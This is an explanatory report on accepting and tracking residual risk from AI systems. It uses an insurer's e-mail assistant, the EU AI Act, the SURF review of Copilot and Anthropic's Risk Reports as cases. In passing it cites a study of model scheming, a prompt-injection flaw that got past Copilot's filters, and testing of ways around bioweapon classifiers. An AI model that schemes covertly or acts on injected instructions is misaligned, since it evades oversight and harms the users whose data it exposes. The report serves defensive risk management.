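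Customers will need other protection during those weeks. The insurer could limit the assistant to writing drafts, which handlers would check and send from their own mailboxes. If the handlers caught 90% of bad drafts, this would save about $34,000. Even at $7.50 an e-mail, twice what approval will cost, handling the roughly 3,000 affected e-mails this way would cost about $23,000.

Plans like this tend to slip. If Hale's acceptance of the higher risk ends on the day of the last milestone and the project is late, Hale must decide whether to sign again or leave the assistant unable to send e-mail.

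### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. Their measures must leave a residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system overall.

The overall test matters because small risks add up. Suppose the insurer accepts any single risk of up to $150,000 a year. The remaining disclosures ($30,000) and the wrong advice about cover ($144,000) both pass. If the assistant had five more risks as large as the wrong advice, each would still pass, but the total would be $894,000 a year.

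Article 9 also sets an order for the measures. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds mitigation and controls, where appropriate, for risks it can't eliminate. It also gives the organisations that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training. If the insurer were subject to this rule, it couldn't rely on a warning that "answers may contain errors" to deal with the wrong advice when it could display the policy's exclusions beside each answer. Because the rule requires design measures as far as they are technically feasible, a provider may have to make a change that it would reject if it ranked measures by net benefit.

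High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring, or assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. They also include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The insurer's assistant answers staff questions and sends e-mail, so it probably isn't high-risk. If the insurer used it to price individuals' health insurance, Article 9 would probably apply, and the insurer would count as the provider because it built the system. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

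The Article requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand, but it sets no number for an acceptable risk.

### Risks that fall on other people

Hale can accept a $50,000 loss on the insurer's behalf. It is less clear whether Hale can accept the disclosure of a customer's medical history, because the customer bears that harm and gets little of the benefit.

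Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss this division of responsibility for the most capable AI models in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, drawing on the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think relevant and affected parties, such as regulators, users and developers, need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. Yet they also make the risk owner responsible for choosing whether to accept a risk or spend more on it. These positions are compatible if others set the limit and the owner decides within it, but the paper doesn't explain how affected people would take part.

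Asking every customer isn't practical, and a clause in the policy terms would give them little choice. A regulator can act for them in some cases. Under EU data-protection law, an organisation whose assessment still shows a high risk after its own measures must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. For lower risks, the insurer can have someone other than the head of claims set the limit on harm to customers, with advice from customer representatives. Hale could then set a stricter limit but not a looser one, however much money the assistant saves.

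### An example of adding a further guardrail

Feakins and colleagues say that safety cases in safety-critical industries would require developers to document every action taken on a residual risk. Their example is a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human preferences to discourage harmful answers. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The preference training also makes the model more sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users, and the owner may then accept this risk.

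The steps are in a sound order, and each one records why the previous measure wasn't enough. But the example stops before the most important decision, which is whether to accept the risk that remains. Sycophancy is a side effect of a control, whereas the original risk was that the model would help with a weapon. Some harmful requests will still succeed after both kinds of training, and the example doesn't estimate how many.

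Feakins and colleagues introduce deliberative alignment as a further guardrail, but it may also overlap with the preference training before it, since both change the model itself. As with a second filter, the developer needs to know how often deliberative alignment stops requests that the preference training alone would have let through.

Before signing, the owner also needs to know how many cases a percentage represents and have some idea of the harm in each. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the same technique cut scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the rest may fall under the residual risk the developer accepts. If a model carried out a million tasks like those in the tests, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 cases.

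### The Dutch assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot

SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, has published a fuller record of such decisions. With the consultancy Privacy Company, it carried out a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an organisation's own documents and mail. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reports that the first assessment found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) relayed the resulting advice to school boards. SURF chose to avoid the risk but stated when it would reopen the decision. It would withdraw its advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the four high risks.

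Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) gave new ratings nine months later:

| Remaining risk | Rating | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or incomplete personal data in replies | Medium, formerly high | Institutions decide which tasks are suitable, monitor the quality of the work and send SURF copies of complaints. |
| Microsoft keeps pseudonymised usage data for 18 months | Medium, formerly high | SURF reassesses in half a year, after Microsoft's announced changes. |
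| Nine others | Low | Institutions take the recommended measures, including privacy-friendly settings and blocking access to Bing. |

SURF now considered limited use possible. There were still eleven risks, but two of the four high risks had dropped to medium and the other two to low.

Privacy Company rates these risks as low only if the institutions take the recommended measures. A university that copied "low" into its register and left Bing access on would be recording a rating that didn't apply to it. The improvement also depends partly on measures that Microsoft had announced but not yet delivered, or that nobody could yet verify. Under the definition of residual risk used here, a measure that has only been announced shouldn't lower a rating.

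The two risks stayed at medium partly because institutions didn't have enough information about Copilot's filters for harmful content and "workplace harms", and couldn't switch them off or adjust them. A filter that wrongly removes text can leave an answer about a person incomplete, so SURF asked for complaints about incorrect filtering too.

According to PPC Land, the new ratings came after SURF and the Dutch government's supplier management office negotiated extensively with Microsoft. A single insurer would have less influence over a supplier of that size, and might have to either accept a risk or not buy the product.

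SURF had warned that the medium risks could return to high if Microsoft did too little. On 27 May 2026, more than eight months after the update, Kimmijser reported in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the latest reassessment left the advice unchanged and that the four former high risks were now "mitigated or reduced". Kimmijser works for Microsoft, and that phrase would also describe a risk that is still medium, so an institution should take the current ratings from the reassessment itself.

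### Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept its account of remaining risk separate from its list of planned improvements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must analyse the risk left after mitigations and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the planned improvements as goals with target dates, much like a plan of action and milestones. However, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic does not consider these goals hard commitments.

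The two documents correspond only in part:

| Threat | What remained in 2026 | What the Roadmap planned as of 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Low risk in August, up from very low in February | Records and AI monitoring of critical development work by 1 January 2027. The separate alignment goal has ended. |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Higher rating in August, after Anthropic found its filters off on one path | Maintain or improve present protections. The dated goal for testing the filters is complete. |
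| Automated research and development | Very low risk in February, on an argument that outside reviewers found inadequate | Broad security improvements by 1 July 2027, and policy proposals by 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027 |

The filter failure most closely matches the insurer's own problems. Anthropic hires outside contractors to rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* attributes the failure to a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and alert logging. Because no alerts were logged, the gap looked like a period with nothing to flag.

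Anthropic later had a model review all the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the reviewing model can also miss misuse.

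The Roadmap's completed goal addressed a different weakness. Anthropic (2026) built an automated system to find ways past its biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with outside testers across eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. Such a test shows how well a running filter resists attack, but it would not reveal that the filter is off for 50,000 people, whereas a regular test item on that path could.

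Anthropic's plan for misaligned models became less substantial as the risk rating rose. Anthropic had aimed to improve its alignment assessments and its checks on training data by 1 October 2026. On 19 October it retired the goal, reporting that the company had met much of it but had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped the routine check of training data, which had found nothing that existing reviews missed. These are reasonable grounds for changing the goal, but no dated alignment goal has replaced it. In the policy's table of thresholds, the company's plan for this threat is mainly to describe its models, monitoring and level of risk in the Risk Reports.

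Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but the broadest security goal is not due until July. If the capability arrives first, only the measures already running will provide protection.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) makes changes of plan easy to trace because it keeps each goal's earlier wording, target date and stated confidence. One goal was to simulate a highly secure research environment, including physical security. Anthropic moved the date for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to free staff for other security work. In October it said it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal but hadn't focused on the physical controls. A team that overwrites old dates and descriptions loses this information.

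Outside review is a further but limited check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's section on automated research and concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. This criticism of the argument doesn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request one, but had not done so for the August report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

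### Events that reopen an entry

An acceptance is valid only while the facts behind it hold. The insurer can name in advance the events that would change those facts, and what happens after each:

| Event | Insurer's response |
|---|---|
| New model or filter version | Repeat the tests before switching. |
| New tool or data source | Map the new paths and rate them before connecting it. |
| Rise in misses | Reopen the entry if a monthly test finds 29 or more misses in 200 fresh items. |
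| Published weakness | Find out within one working day whether the assistant is affected. |
| Incident | Stop the affected path and find the cause. |
| Expired acceptance | Switch off outgoing e-mail unless Hale signs again. |

Anthropic has a similar rule for new models. When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a new analysis without waiting for the next Risk Report. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from then to publish one, so the model may already be in use.

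A new tool can invalidate an entry even if every filter works as before. If the insurer connected the assistant to its payment system, an injected instruction could cause a false payment as well as a disclosure, and Hale's $30,000 wouldn't cover that.

The threshold for misses has to allow for chance. If the true miss rate is 10%, a test of 200 items will produce 20 misses on average, but about 3% of tests will produce 29 or more. With monthly tests, a threshold of 29 would therefore give one false alarm in roughly three years. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, a single test would have about a 98% chance of reaching the threshold. If it rose only to 15%, the chance would be about 60%, so a smaller change might take a few months to show.

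A published weakness may concern software that the organisation doesn't control. In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an outsider obtain information through injected instructions. Aim Security, which discovered it, reported that both the filter for injected instructions and the restrictions on outgoing links had failed. Microsoft corrected the flaw in its own service, so customers had nothing to install and no update went through their change processes. Someone therefore has to read the supplier's advisories, or the evidence in the register will describe a system that has since changed.

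A single incident between 15 December and 31 March doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, because at 0.6 disclosures a year the chance of at least one in that period is about one in six. The team should still look for the cause, because an approver's mistake and a path without approval need different repairs. If the estimate were right, the chance of two disclosures in that period would be only a little over 1%, so the team should stop relying on the estimate if two occur.

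The expiry date covers changes that nobody noticed. It works only if the permission ends by default on that date. If the assistant keeps sending e-mail after 31 March while a reminder sits in Hale's inbox, the insurer is running a risk that no one has accepted.
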